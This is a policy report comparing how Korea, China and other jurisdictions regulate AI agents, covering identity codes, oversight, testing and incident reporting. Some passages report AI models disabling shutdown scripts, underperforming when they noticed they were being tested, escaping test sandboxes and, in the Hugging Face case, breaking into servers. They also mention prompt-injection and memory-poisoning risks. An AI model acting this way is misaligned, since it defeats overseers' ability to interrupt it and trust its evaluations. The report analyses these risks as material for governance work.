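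These duties resemble Europe's, but they may not apply to the employer. The Act distinguishes companies that offer an AI service from users who receive one. An employer that buys an AI agent to sort job applicants appears to be a user, so the duty to arrange human supervision would fall on the company that sold the agent. That company can build a review screen but can't ensure that the employer's recruiters have time to use it. The EU avoids this gap by placing separate duties on deployers.

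Operators of the most powerful AI systems must also identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. The threshold is 10²⁶ calculations in training, ten times the EU's, so fewer models qualify. Unlike the EU's Act, the Korean Act doesn't specify adversarial testing.

The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order a company to correct or stop it. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and fines apply to three failures: not telling users about the AI, not appointing a required representative, and disobeying an order. A company that neglects human supervision can therefore be fined only if it also disobeys an order to correct or stop the breach. The fine is small for a large developer, but an order to stop a service could cost it far more.

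The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so it will impose none before late January 2027. The delay gives small companies time to learn the new law. It matters less for the supervision duties, because a company must already receive an order and have a chance to comply before it can be fined.

The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within a government-funded electronics laboratory, and the Act gave it a legal basis. It studies AI risks, develops ways to test for them and works with institutes abroad, including on the joint tests of agents in 2025. The ministry, not the institute, has the power to fine a company or order it to change an agent. But the ministry will need the institute's expertise, because inspectors can't enforce a duty to supervise an agent until they have a way to check whether the supervision is adequate.

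## How does China set rules and standards for agents?

China has not yet passed a general AI law like those of the European Union and South Korea. Its main texts on agents from 2026 are a policy document, a set of technical standards, a risk framework and an industry pledge, none of which is legally binding. Companies still have reason to follow them, because some of the bodies behind them also enforce binding rules on data and online services, and officials plan to make part of the standards compulsory.

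### Who writes the rules, and which ones bind

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and data, and can punish companies that break the relevant laws. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the technology industry and steers its technical work. The market regulator approves national standards together with the Standardization Administration, whose expert committees draft many of them. One of these committees, TC260, handles cybersecurity. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, brings companies together and runs technical projects but has no power to regulate.

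| Body | Main text that covers agents | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| National legislature | Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law | It is law, but it mostly commits the state to act |
| CAC, industry ministry and economic planning agency | Implementation Opinions, May 2026 | No, it directs officials |
| Market regulator and Standardization Administration | Seven interconnection standards, June 2026 | Not yet; officials plan to make the identity codes mandatory |
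| TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | No |
| CAICT and 19 other organisations | Self-discipline convention, November 2026 | No, it is a voluntary pledge |

The legislature added Article 20 in October 2025. The article commits the government to support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A company that deploys a careless agent would be more likely to break older laws than Article 20. One of these is the personal information law, which allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover.

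This reliance on softer instruments seems deliberate. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that CAC has not rushed to write new binding rules since its generative AI rules, and instead keeps its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks. TC260 also publishes practice guides, which the law firm Morrison Foerster classes as practical guidance rather than regulation.

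Responsibilities overlap. The industry ministry issued a guide to AI standards jointly with CAC and other agencies in 2024, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated. According to *China Information and Communications Research Institute, together with the industry* (2026), CAICT began work on its own "trusted handshake" protocol for agents in May 2026, only weeks before the national standards on the same subject came out.

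### The May 2026 policy on agents

CAC and its two partners issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* on 8 May. The Opinions define agents by five abilities: perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the government wants to encourage 19 uses, in fields from scientific research to public services.

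The policy has two aims that can conflict. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official cited leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control as reasons for issuing the policy. But the official also called it a step towards an existing target of having more than 70% of potential users adopt agents and similar products by 2027. That target gives the officials who must meet it a reason to approve agents quickly. The policy addresses this conflict by starting with easier uses and proceeding "from the easy to the difficult and step by step", in Sinocism's translation.

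Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a translation of the policy. The policy's most useful idea for supervision is to sort an agent's decisions into three groups: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. A company could reserve changes to a supplier's bank details for its staff, require authorisation for large payments, and let its purchasing agent compare quotes freely. The user must also keep the right to know what the agent does and the final say over it. The policy leaves developers and deployers to work out which decisions go in which group, and the right to the final say gives little real control to an employee with 400 payments to approve.

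The policy also sorts agents by where they are used. In sensitive sectors, CAC and the sector's regulator are to decide which uses to permit, and can require companies to file details of their agents, test them and recall faulty ones. For entertainment and office work, the policy relies on self-assessment, reporting, online platforms' rules and industry self-regulation. Geopolitechs expects this to make riskier markets more expensive to enter, with a medical or financial agent needing far more testing and documentation than an office assistant. Focusing inspectors' time on sensitive sectors is sensible, but some office agents also carry financial risk, such as purchasing agents that can move large sums of money.

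The proposed registration platform is at an early stage, and officials have been asked only to "explore" it. The platform would manage agents' digital identities, help people and other agents find them, and hold declarations of what each one can do. Officials and users could look up an agent's developer, how it is deployed, the protocols it uses and any certificates it has earned. A register would also make recalls more practical, because recalling an agent requires knowing where it is running.

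A policy document cannot create fines under Chinese law, so its effect depends on who chooses or has to follow it. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer whose views appear in *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, thinks the policy is mainly for governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and large platform companies, and gives them rules for trials and deployment. If a state-owned bank adopts those rules, its software suppliers will probably have to follow them too. Wang expects narrow laws on particular risks to come later. The government has shown that it will use binding powers over agents when it thinks national interests are at stake. About two weeks before the policy appeared, it blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus and ordered the parties to undo the deal.

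### One agent's path through the seven standards

On 26 June the Standardization Administration presented seven standards, known together as GB/Z 185-2026, for connecting agents made by different companies. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, written for European standards bodies, reports that officials introduced them because agents can't work together, people can't easily trace them, and innovation costs too much. Two American protocols already do some of this work. Anthropic's MCP connects agents to tools, and Google's A2A connects agents to each other. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) argues that neither has produced an international consensus or fully meets the industry's needs.

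Suppose a Chinese manufacturer wants its purchasing agent to arrange transport with a haulage company's agent. The ministry's explanation implies roughly these steps:

1. The manufacturer registers its agent. A registration service verifies the agent, opens an account for it, allocates a unique identity code and issues credentials. The haulage company does the same.
2. Each company publishes a description of what its agent can do, and updates the description when that changes.
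3. The purchasing agent asks a discovery service for agents that can carry a ten-tonne load, and receives the haulage agent's details.
4. The two agents check each other's identity before any other exchange. Each side uses the result to decide what the other may see or do.
5. The agents settle the price and date, either directly or in a group that includes a warehouse's agent.
6. The haulage agent calls an outside tool, such as a lorry booking system, in a standard format.

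If a criminal steals the haulage agent's credentials, the registration service can suspend the account. It can reactivate the account later or revoke it for good.

The companies involved have tried out parts of this system. Ma reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that the software firm Inspur joined Huawei, Tsinghua University and others in a first group of pilot users in December 2025, and has since confirmed that the standards work in real business. This is useful evidence that the system can be built, but because Inspur helped write the standards, it only weakly supports the claim that the system makes agents safer.

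The letters GB/Z mark guiding technical documents, the least binding kind of national standard. The catalogue entry for *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026), the part on identity codes, describes a standard way to authenticate agents and tell them apart. The Standardization Administration plans to make this part mandatory after pilot users have tested it and reported back. Chinese law forbids companies to sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China, including foreign ones, may need a Chinese identifier once the part is mandatory. The administration is also preparing standards for auditing agents and for trade between them, but has not made clear whether those will be mandatory.

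### What an identity code can and cannot prevent

Identity codes work best against impersonation, and they help investigators trace a harmful action to the company behind it. They can't show that a genuine agent will behave well. If the supplier's real agent passed on false bank details because it had read a hidden instruction, it would still pass every identity check. Someone also has to test an agent to confirm that the published description of its abilities is accurate.

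The break-ins of July 2026 would have been hard to prevent with identity codes, because OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers through security flaws, where they wouldn't have had to show a code. A code might have helped if the agents had used an ordinary service that required one, since the service could have refused them or told Hugging Face whose they were.

In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing agents' risks, including traceable identity, least privilege, checks while the agent is running, the ability to interrupt it, and human oversight. They judge that some of the ten are much better established than others, and that managing groups of agents is still a research problem. Registration makes it easier to identify the agent responsible for an accident, but without the other protections it may not make accidents less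 likely.

### Framework 3.0 and the loss of human control

Geopolitechs wrote in May that many Chinese experts found warnings about runaway agents overstated. They thought these scenarios assumed unlimited resources and permissions, whereas in practice people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and shut it down. The summer's incidents weakened this argument, because OpenAI's agents also had limited permissions and got past them through flaws that nobody knew about.

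By September, official concern was easier to see. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic researchers were warning about. The same day, the government released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260 wrote under CAC's guidance. The first version, in 2024, covered risks within AI systems and in their use. The second added wider effects, such as those on employment, and the third pays much more attention to agents.

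One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control. TC260 wants laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). It also asks whether AI that improves itself could develop faster than people can foresee or manage, and it calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks. Yet TC260 names innovation as the first priority, and it recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under supervision with some room for mistakes.

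In the framework, TC260 warns that loss of control might involve a model acquiring permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypassing safeguards, deceiving its testers or refusing instructions as it pursues a task. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested. It also describes models that broke out of an isolated test and into real systems to improve their scores, which closely resembles the Hugging Face case. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens both operators' ability to interrupt a system and the value of safety tests.

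It treats attacks that an agent starts by itself as a separate danger from criminals' use of AI. An agent may decide to attack a computer system to achieve a legitimate goal, and the attack happens when the model's training, its sandbox and live monitoring are all too weak to prevent it.

TC260 divides the other risks of agents into four groups. In the manufacturer's case, they could take these forms:

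| Risk | What could happen to the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | A thief uses the agent's credentials, or the agent has access to accounts it doesn't need |
| Reasoning and planning | Hidden text in an invoice replaces the agent's goal |
| Tool calls | A tampered tool returns the wrong account number for a supplier |
| Memory | The agent stores a false note about a supplier and relies on it months later |

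The interconnection standards mainly address the first row. The last row deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a false memory can cause harm long after the attack, when nobody is looking for it. Clearing the agent's memory between tasks would remove the danger, but it would also erase everything useful the agent had learned about its suppliers.

The framework also has guidelines for the people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI, and an appendix on managing the risks of agents. None of it is mandatory, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed for China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), thinks regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. This is plausible, since the regulator that guided the drafting can also investigate a company for breaking data law. However, each official may apply or ignore the benchmark,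 so it gives companies less certainty than a rule would, and a person harmed by an agent has no right to rely on it.

### Courts and industry pledges

A person harmed by an agent can sue. The Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to software agents, so liability depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, not just on whether the agent caused a loss. If the manufacturer's agent cancelled another customer's delivery to free up a lorry, a court would look at what the manufacturer and the developer had done to prevent it.

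The Hangzhou Internet Court reasoned similarly in a case about a chatbot that gave a user incorrect information about a university and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court held that an AI system can't make a binding promise of its own, applied the ordinary test of fault to the company, and rejected the user's claim.

Fault-based liability rewards companies that take precautions, and it protects a careful developer from paying for a failure that nobody could have foreseen. It could also give voluntary texts some legal force, because a judge may consult the national standards or Framework 3.0 when deciding what reasonable care required. But the victim often has to prove fault, while the company holds the logs. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. The victim would not have to prove fault, but small developers might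 find the insurance too expensive.

The most recent text is an industry self-discipline convention on agents, which CAICT and companies including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi launched on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures. Four concern trust, security, internal governance and user protection. The other four are more about spreading agents than restraining them, and cover shared infrastructure, compatibility, wider industrial use and broader access.

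The 20 founders agreed to let industry associations and the public oversee how they develop agents. The public can't do much with that promise unless companies publish what goes wrong, and none of the eight measures specifically covers incident reporting. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report from the same conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. They also recommend that operators of systems that could cause widespread, irreversible harm set danger thresholds before deployment and keep the means to take over, roll back or shut down.

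The May policy offers one way to put pressure on companies that break such pledges. It encourages industry bodies to set up voluntary credit ratings and to mark down companies for abusing the technology, advertising falsely or hiding defects. A company with a poor rating could lose customers. But the largest companies will probably have the most influence over the associations that would rate them.

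### The case for central registration, and its costs

Officials defend a common identity system on grounds of safety and cost. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) cites the state broadcaster as saying that companies could plug in standard components, spend less on development and launch products sooner. The industry ministry adds that users could see an agent's identity, what it can do and how far to trust it. There is also a good argument for acting early, because it is much easier to agree on one kind of identifier before millions of agents use incompatible ones.

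The strongest objection concerns surveillance, mainly through the services that, under the standards, authenticate agents, help them find each other and route their messages. A register that lists only developers and certificates would reveal little about the people who use agents. But if the operators of those services keep records, they could learn that someone's personal agent had contacted a clinic, a lawyer and a journalist in the same week, even without reading a message. The Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to assist the police and state security agencies.

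China's national internet ID for people, a voluntary scheme that began in 2025, met a similar objection. While it was still a proposal, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared it to fitting a monitor to everyone's online activity. Another worry is that officials could suspend an agent's identity to silence unwelcome opinions as well as to stop a dangerous agent, because the May policy requires agents' behaviour to conform to "mainstream societal values" as well as the law.

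A registration service could reduce the risk by signing a credential once and letting other agents verify the signature themselves, so the service gets no record of where the agent uses it. This makes a stolen credential harder to block quickly, because the other agents need a way to find out that it is no longer valid. They could regularly download a list of revoked credentials, which would leave a short delay but no record of individual dealings.

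The amount of work registration takes depends largely on what counts as one agent. The ministry says that each code belongs to a single agent, but one purchasing agent may start dozens of short-lived copies to handle separate orders. A company with 40 agents that each start 50 copies a day would need 40 registrations if a code covers an agent and all its copies, but 2,000 a day if every copy needs its own. At five minutes of checking each, those 2,000 would take about 167 hours. Automatic registration would avoid this work but verify very little. If all the copies share one code, the company has to keep its own records of which copy did what.

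Under a mandatory identity standard, a foreign developer might have to maintain a separate identity system for China, and a small Chinese developer would have to pay for verification before it had any customers. This burden is easier to justify for agents that make payments or control equipment for other organisations than for a program that sorts one person's photographs. The May policy already separates sensitive sectors from everyday uses, and a mandatory standard could do the same.

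## Where do the national approaches agree and differ?

Governments largely agree on what a safe agent should be like, but they disagree about who has to make it safe and what happens to companies that don't. The clearest statement of the common ground is a list of ten principles for agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a two-day meeting in Singapore in May 2026.

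### Ten principles and what the agreement is worth

| Principle | What it asks for | Firmest government position so far |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the access the present task needs | Advice, including in the US, Singapore and China |
| Traceable identity | Proof of which agent acted, and for whom | Chinese identity codes, which officials plan to make mandatory |
| Auditability | Records from which others can reconstruct events | EU law, for high-risk uses |
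| Validated deployment | Tests and release criteria that match the agent's autonomy | EU law, for high-risk uses |
| Adversarial resilience | The ability to withstand, detect and recover from attacks | EU law, for high-risk uses and the most powerful models |
| Multi-agent stability | Protection against failures that arise between agents | Advice |
| Runtime assurance | Evidence that the agent still behaves as it did in testing | EU law, for high-risk uses |
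| Interruptibility | A way to pause, stop and reverse the agent that it can't tamper with | EU law, for high-risk uses |
| Legibility | Explanations that people can understand | EU and South Korean law, for some uses |
| Human oversight | Human decisions at defined points | EU and South Korean law, for some uses |

Auditability and legibility are easy to confuse. A complete log may show that a hiring agent rejected an applicant at 10:14 after reading her CV, but not why.

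More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as people from the EU's AI Office, the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, and China's CAICT. No US government official is on the list. The contributors all took part as individuals, and the text describes itself as "not a policy document".

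The agreement shows that experts from rival companies and countries can settle on what to guard against. Some of those companies have also built similar controls. OpenAI's coding agent starts without network access, for example, and Huawei forbids agents on its phones from disabling the back key or the function that closes a program. But companies and officials read each other's documents, so ten texts that recommend least privilege don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence that it works. The agreement also doesn't bind any government.

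The contributors also set aside the important danger of agents that work exactly as designed but effectively pursue the wrong goal. Their principles deal with agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. The contributors met two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents' goals were at least part of the problem.

### The eight jurisdictions side by side

The table shows the position in early December 2026. The US row covers federal policy unless it mentions a state.

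| | Legal force | Main institution | Agent identity | Human oversight | Testing | Incident reporting | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Advice; some binding state laws | NIST's testing centre (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) | Concept paper | Advice | By agreement | Voluntary; California binds the largest developers | No general power |
| EU | Binding | AI Office and national authorities | AI must identify itself to people | Required for high-risk uses from December 2027 | Required for the most powerful models; mostly self-assessment for high-risk uses | Required, with fines | Yes |
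| South Korea | Binding, with small fines | Science ministry | Users must know about the AI | Required for high-impact uses | Risk assessment for the most powerful AI | No dedicated channel in the AI law | Yes |
| China | Advice on agents; binding rules on online services | CAC | Codes, voluntary for now | Policy gives users the final say | Security assessment for some public services | Through cybersecurity rules | Yes, for services that break binding rules |
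| Japan | Law without fines | AI strategy headquarters | No specific rule | Advice | Voluntary, except in some government purchasing | Some government purchasing only | Not under the AI law |
| Singapore | Advice | IMDA | Advice | Advice on checkpoints | Voluntary toolkits | Proposed, with no threshold set | Only under other laws |
| United Kingdom | Advice; laws for some sectors | AISI | No specific rule | Advice | By agreement | No general duty | No general power |
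| Australia | Advice; existing laws | AI Safety Institute | Advice | Advice | Mostly voluntary | No general duty | Only under other laws |

A row in the table can make a country's approach look stronger or weaker than it is in daily practice. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Japan's government can also publicise a company's failure to comply, which Prabhakar and colleagues say may matter more to a well-known firm than a small fine would. Under a 2026 guideline, firms that sell generative AI to the Japanese government must have it checked again after a major model update. In Australia, New South Wales requires its own agencies to ask whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance.

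### Stopping, reporting and identifying

The power to stop a system matters most when a developer disagrees with the people who tested it. If testers found that an agent could disable its own stop control, the EU's AI Office could take action against the model, while AISI could only warn the developer and ministers. A warning may work faster than a formal order if the developer cooperates. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions, excluding the US and China, and found that 11 have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

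Rules on incident reporting differ just as much. Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four elements: who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens if it isn't sent. They found 27 provisions on reporting, 19 of which state no consequence for failing to report. Even the EU's duty on developers of the most powerful models sets no deadline more specific than "without undue delay".

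Many countries handle AI incidents under reporting rules written for other problems, such as data breaches or financial crime, and the original reporting triggers still apply. The gym agent caused no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment when it cancelled a stranger's booking, so most of these rules would not have required a report. California has a law written for AI, which covers "critical safety incidents" involving models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its categories of harm differ from those in the EU's law, so a developer may have to report an event under one law but not the other. Neither law requires reports of near misses.

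Governments also want identification for different purposes. The EU wants a person to know that they are dealing with AI. China wants officials and other companies to know which registered agent is acting. Singapore and the US concentrate on credentials that let a company control its agents and trace what they did. An agent can satisfy one of these aims and fail another. For example, if an agent tells a bank only that it is an AI, the bank still doesn't know who authorised a payment.

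Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that meets the EU's transparency rules may still break China's rules on labelling AI-generated content. A developer can usually add both labels, so the rules seem to duplicate work more than they conflict. Mandatory identity codes in China would add to that work.

### Why do the approaches differ?

Legal tradition seems to explain much, but not all, of why some countries have a general AI law and others don't. The four common-law countries in the table (the US, the UK, Singapore and Australia) have no such law, while the EU, South Korea and Japan each have one. But China doesn't have one either, although its legal system is closer to the civil-law tradition. Common-law legislatures also sometimes write strict rules, such as Britain's Online Safety Act and California's law on the largest models.

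Hosting leading developers explains even less about the legal force of a country's rules. The US and China both host them but regulate very differently. Of the other six jurisdictions, the EU and South Korea have binding duties with fines, and the rest rely mostly on advice.

Whether a country hosts leading AI developers may better explain whom its rules address. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions in the 20 jurisdictions they studied, none of which hosts a leading developer. Ninety forbid a use of AI, and only 24 concern what a system can do. This focus on use makes sense for a country that can punish misuse at home but can't easily inspect training abroad. However, the study leaves out the US and China, so it can't show that host countries behave differently.

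Security priorities help explain which agencies are in charge and what they test. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and focused it more sharply on serious security risks. In China, the internet regulator leads on agents, and American security agencies helped write the US advice. All these governments worry about hacking, but only some have made safeguards compulsory.

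Industrial policy also can't by itself explain why the governments in the table chose different rules, because they all want companies to adopt AI. It better explains timing and concessions, such as the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties and South Korea's grace period for fines.

National approaches may differ mainly because governments extend the institutions they already have. The EU has long regulated products before sale, and its AI Act does the same. China already licensed and supervised online services, so a register of agents is a natural next step. Britain had strong regulators for particular industries and asked them to cover AI. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 bodies involved in governing AI, of which 113 existed before taking on that work and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. They treat this reliance on old institutions as a hypothesis for further research.

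If they are right, we would expect the rules to be weakest for dangers that no existing regulator was responsible for. One such danger is an agent that escapes from a developer's internal test. Nobody has bought the agent yet, so a product regulator has little reason to look, and any company it hacks may be in another country.

### What an ISO certificate covers

International standards could reduce the cost to companies of dealing with some of these differences. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify that it meets the standard. Related standards define common terms (ISO/IEC 22989), give guidance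 on managing risk (ISO/IEC 23894) and set requirements for the auditors (ISO/IEC 42006).

The certificate covers the organisation's management, so an auditor can issue it without testing how any particular agent behaves. For example, the auditor might check that the company has a procedure for approving new tools and follows it. If a manager later uses that procedure to connect the agent to the payroll system, the certificate stays valid even though the auditor never assessed the agent with that access. Certificates normally last three years, with smaller audits in between, so a company that changes its agent's model every three months would use about 12 versions under one certificate.

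The company also sets many of its own targets, so two firms could both earn the certificate while one accepts ten times as many wrong payments as the other. The certificate still gives a buyer evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for investigating faults, but it is poor evidence that faults won't happen.

Newer international work addresses agents more directly. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has published a standard that describes agents by their abilities in perception, planning, memory and execution. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in, has proposed credentials that name both the user and the agent acting for them. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, one draft on authenticating agents still had only the placeholder "TODO Security" in its security section in April 2026.

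Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and other documents relevant to agent identity and judged only one ready for production use. It can prove which program is running, but it doesn't determine what that program may do. None of this work is yet enough to certify that an agent is safe.

### One hiring agent in four markets

A small European firm sells the hiring agent from the discussion of EU law. It builds the agent on an American model and wants to sell it in the United States, the EU, Singapore and China.

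In the EU, the firm needs technical documentation, risk management, logs and a design that lets recruiters oversee the agent, all by December 2027. In the US, it needs no federal approval, but discrimination law applies. Employers in New York City must also have an independent auditor check such tools for bias every year. Singapore's framework is voluntary, though customers may ask the firm to follow it, and data protection law applies. China's personal information law requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. The firm would probably also have to switch to a different model there, because leading American developers don't offer theirs in China.

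| Evidence | Can the firm reuse it? | What it has to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the harness, tools and permissions | Yes, with translation | Update it wherever the tools differ |
| Tests of fixed rules and the stop control | Yes, if the harness is the same | Test new connections |
| Attacks with hidden instructions | In part | Repeat them in each language and with the Chinese model |
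| Fairness tests | The method only | Use local applicants, jobs and legally protected groups |
| Evidence that recruiters catch mistakes | The method only | Measure it at each employer |
| Logs from real use | Totals and anonymised cases | Keep personal data within the limits of local law |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Yes, as evidence of good management | Provide separate evidence about the agent |
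| Legal declarations, registrations and labels | No | Complete them for each market |

A fairness test's method may be usable in another country even when its results don't apply there. New York's audit uses an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If the agent selects 22% of women and 30% of men, the ratio is 22 ÷ 30, or about 0.73. The firm can calculate the same ratio in Singapore, but American results are weak evidence of how the agent treats applicants there. New York also requires comparisons by race and ethnicity, using American categories that don't fit the other markets, and European employers often don't collect such data.

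Changing the model has the largest effect. Suppose the firm has run 4,000 tests on the harness, such as whether it blocks access to another employer's files, and 6,000 on the agent's judgement. The harness tests may still count in China if the harness and tools stay the same, but the firm has to repeat the judgement tests. A firm that puts more of its safeguards outside the model can therefore reuse its evidence more easily, and its protection depends less on the model.

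Even if a firm can reuse all its evidence in another country, that evidence doesn't give it permission to sell there. A European regulator may find a test report from Singapore convincing, but the firm still has to meet each requirement of the AI Act. Regulators would need a legal agreement before they could accept another country's approval in place of their own.

### Would shared evidence formats help?

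Lu and Bengio propose that countries collect evidence about working agents in common formats, so that trusted organisations can combine it without exposing private or commercial information. Their main reason is that no single company or country sees enough failures to identify every new risk.

Countries are more likely to notice an agent's rare mistakes if they combine their records. Suppose an agent makes a particular serious mistake once in a million decisions, and each of four countries records 500,000 decisions. Each country alone has about a 9% chance of seeing the mistake at least twice, which is roughly what it takes to suspect a pattern. If the four combine their records, the chance rises to about 59%.

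Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in the 20 jurisdictions they studied requires one organisation to report on what it controls, and that no body is responsible for combining the reports. If the same fault appears once at each of four companies, it will look like four unrelated accidents. Qiao and colleagues, writing for the World Internet Conference in China, also want countries to produce evidence that others can compare and review, so the idea has support well beyond Lu and Bengio's circle.

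The difficult part is deciding what a record must contain, and Lu and Bengio don't specify a format. A useful record would need at least the model and harness versions, the agent's permissions, its assigned task, its actions, and the safeguard that stopped it. It would also need the total number of decisions, since ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions are far worse than ten in a million. Without the model version, someone might combine the hiring firm's Chinese and European records and treat two different agents as one.

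Even with a common format, companies may send dishonest records or none at all. They may fear lawsuits, and governments may not want rivals to learn about weaknesses in important systems. Near misses would be a sensible place to start, because they reveal weaknesses without exposing a company to the same claims for damages. Institutes that already cooperate could try a small format before anyone attempts a worldwide database.

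### The network of institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the most obvious body to run that trial, because its members have already tested agents together and written guidance on automated tests. It can help institutes measure the same thing in the same way, so the hiring firm would not have to design a new test for every market.

The network has no authority over companies, and its member institutes don't have to accept one another's results. Its new name, which stresses measurement and science, describes its work fairly well.

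China is not among the network's ten founding members. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims include safe and fair AI, according to Qiao and colleagues. If the two bodies develop separate tests for agents, a company that sells in both China and the West could get two sets of results that nobody can compare. The Singapore meeting is valuable partly because researchers from both sides attended.

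### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The U.S. and Chinese governments have also begun to talk directly. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that they held their first AI dialogue around the time of President Xi's visit to Washington in September. After the visit, both announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for incidents.

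ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House wrote "SI" where China's State Council wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) also uses the American term in its headline. The difference between "SI" and "AI" is harmless as long as US law defines them the same way. The quoted passages leave more important questions open, including what counts as an incident, who would answer a call and how quickly.

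The channel could be most useful when one government mistakes an agent's actions for an attack by the other. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the US government. A quick explanation, with technical details that help the company remove the agent, could prevent retaliation, but only if Chinese officials believed it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis, and regular meetings would give officials a chance to learn whom to call and whom to trust.

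Such a call also depends on what the government knows. Federal reporting of control incidents in the US is voluntary, and a developer may be as slow to recognise one as OpenAI was, so the White House might learn about the break-in from Beijing. Qiao and colleagues found that countries are particularly unprepared for cross-border notification and joint exercises. A useful first exercise would have each government trace an invented incident through its own companies and time how long it takes to give the other an accurate answer.
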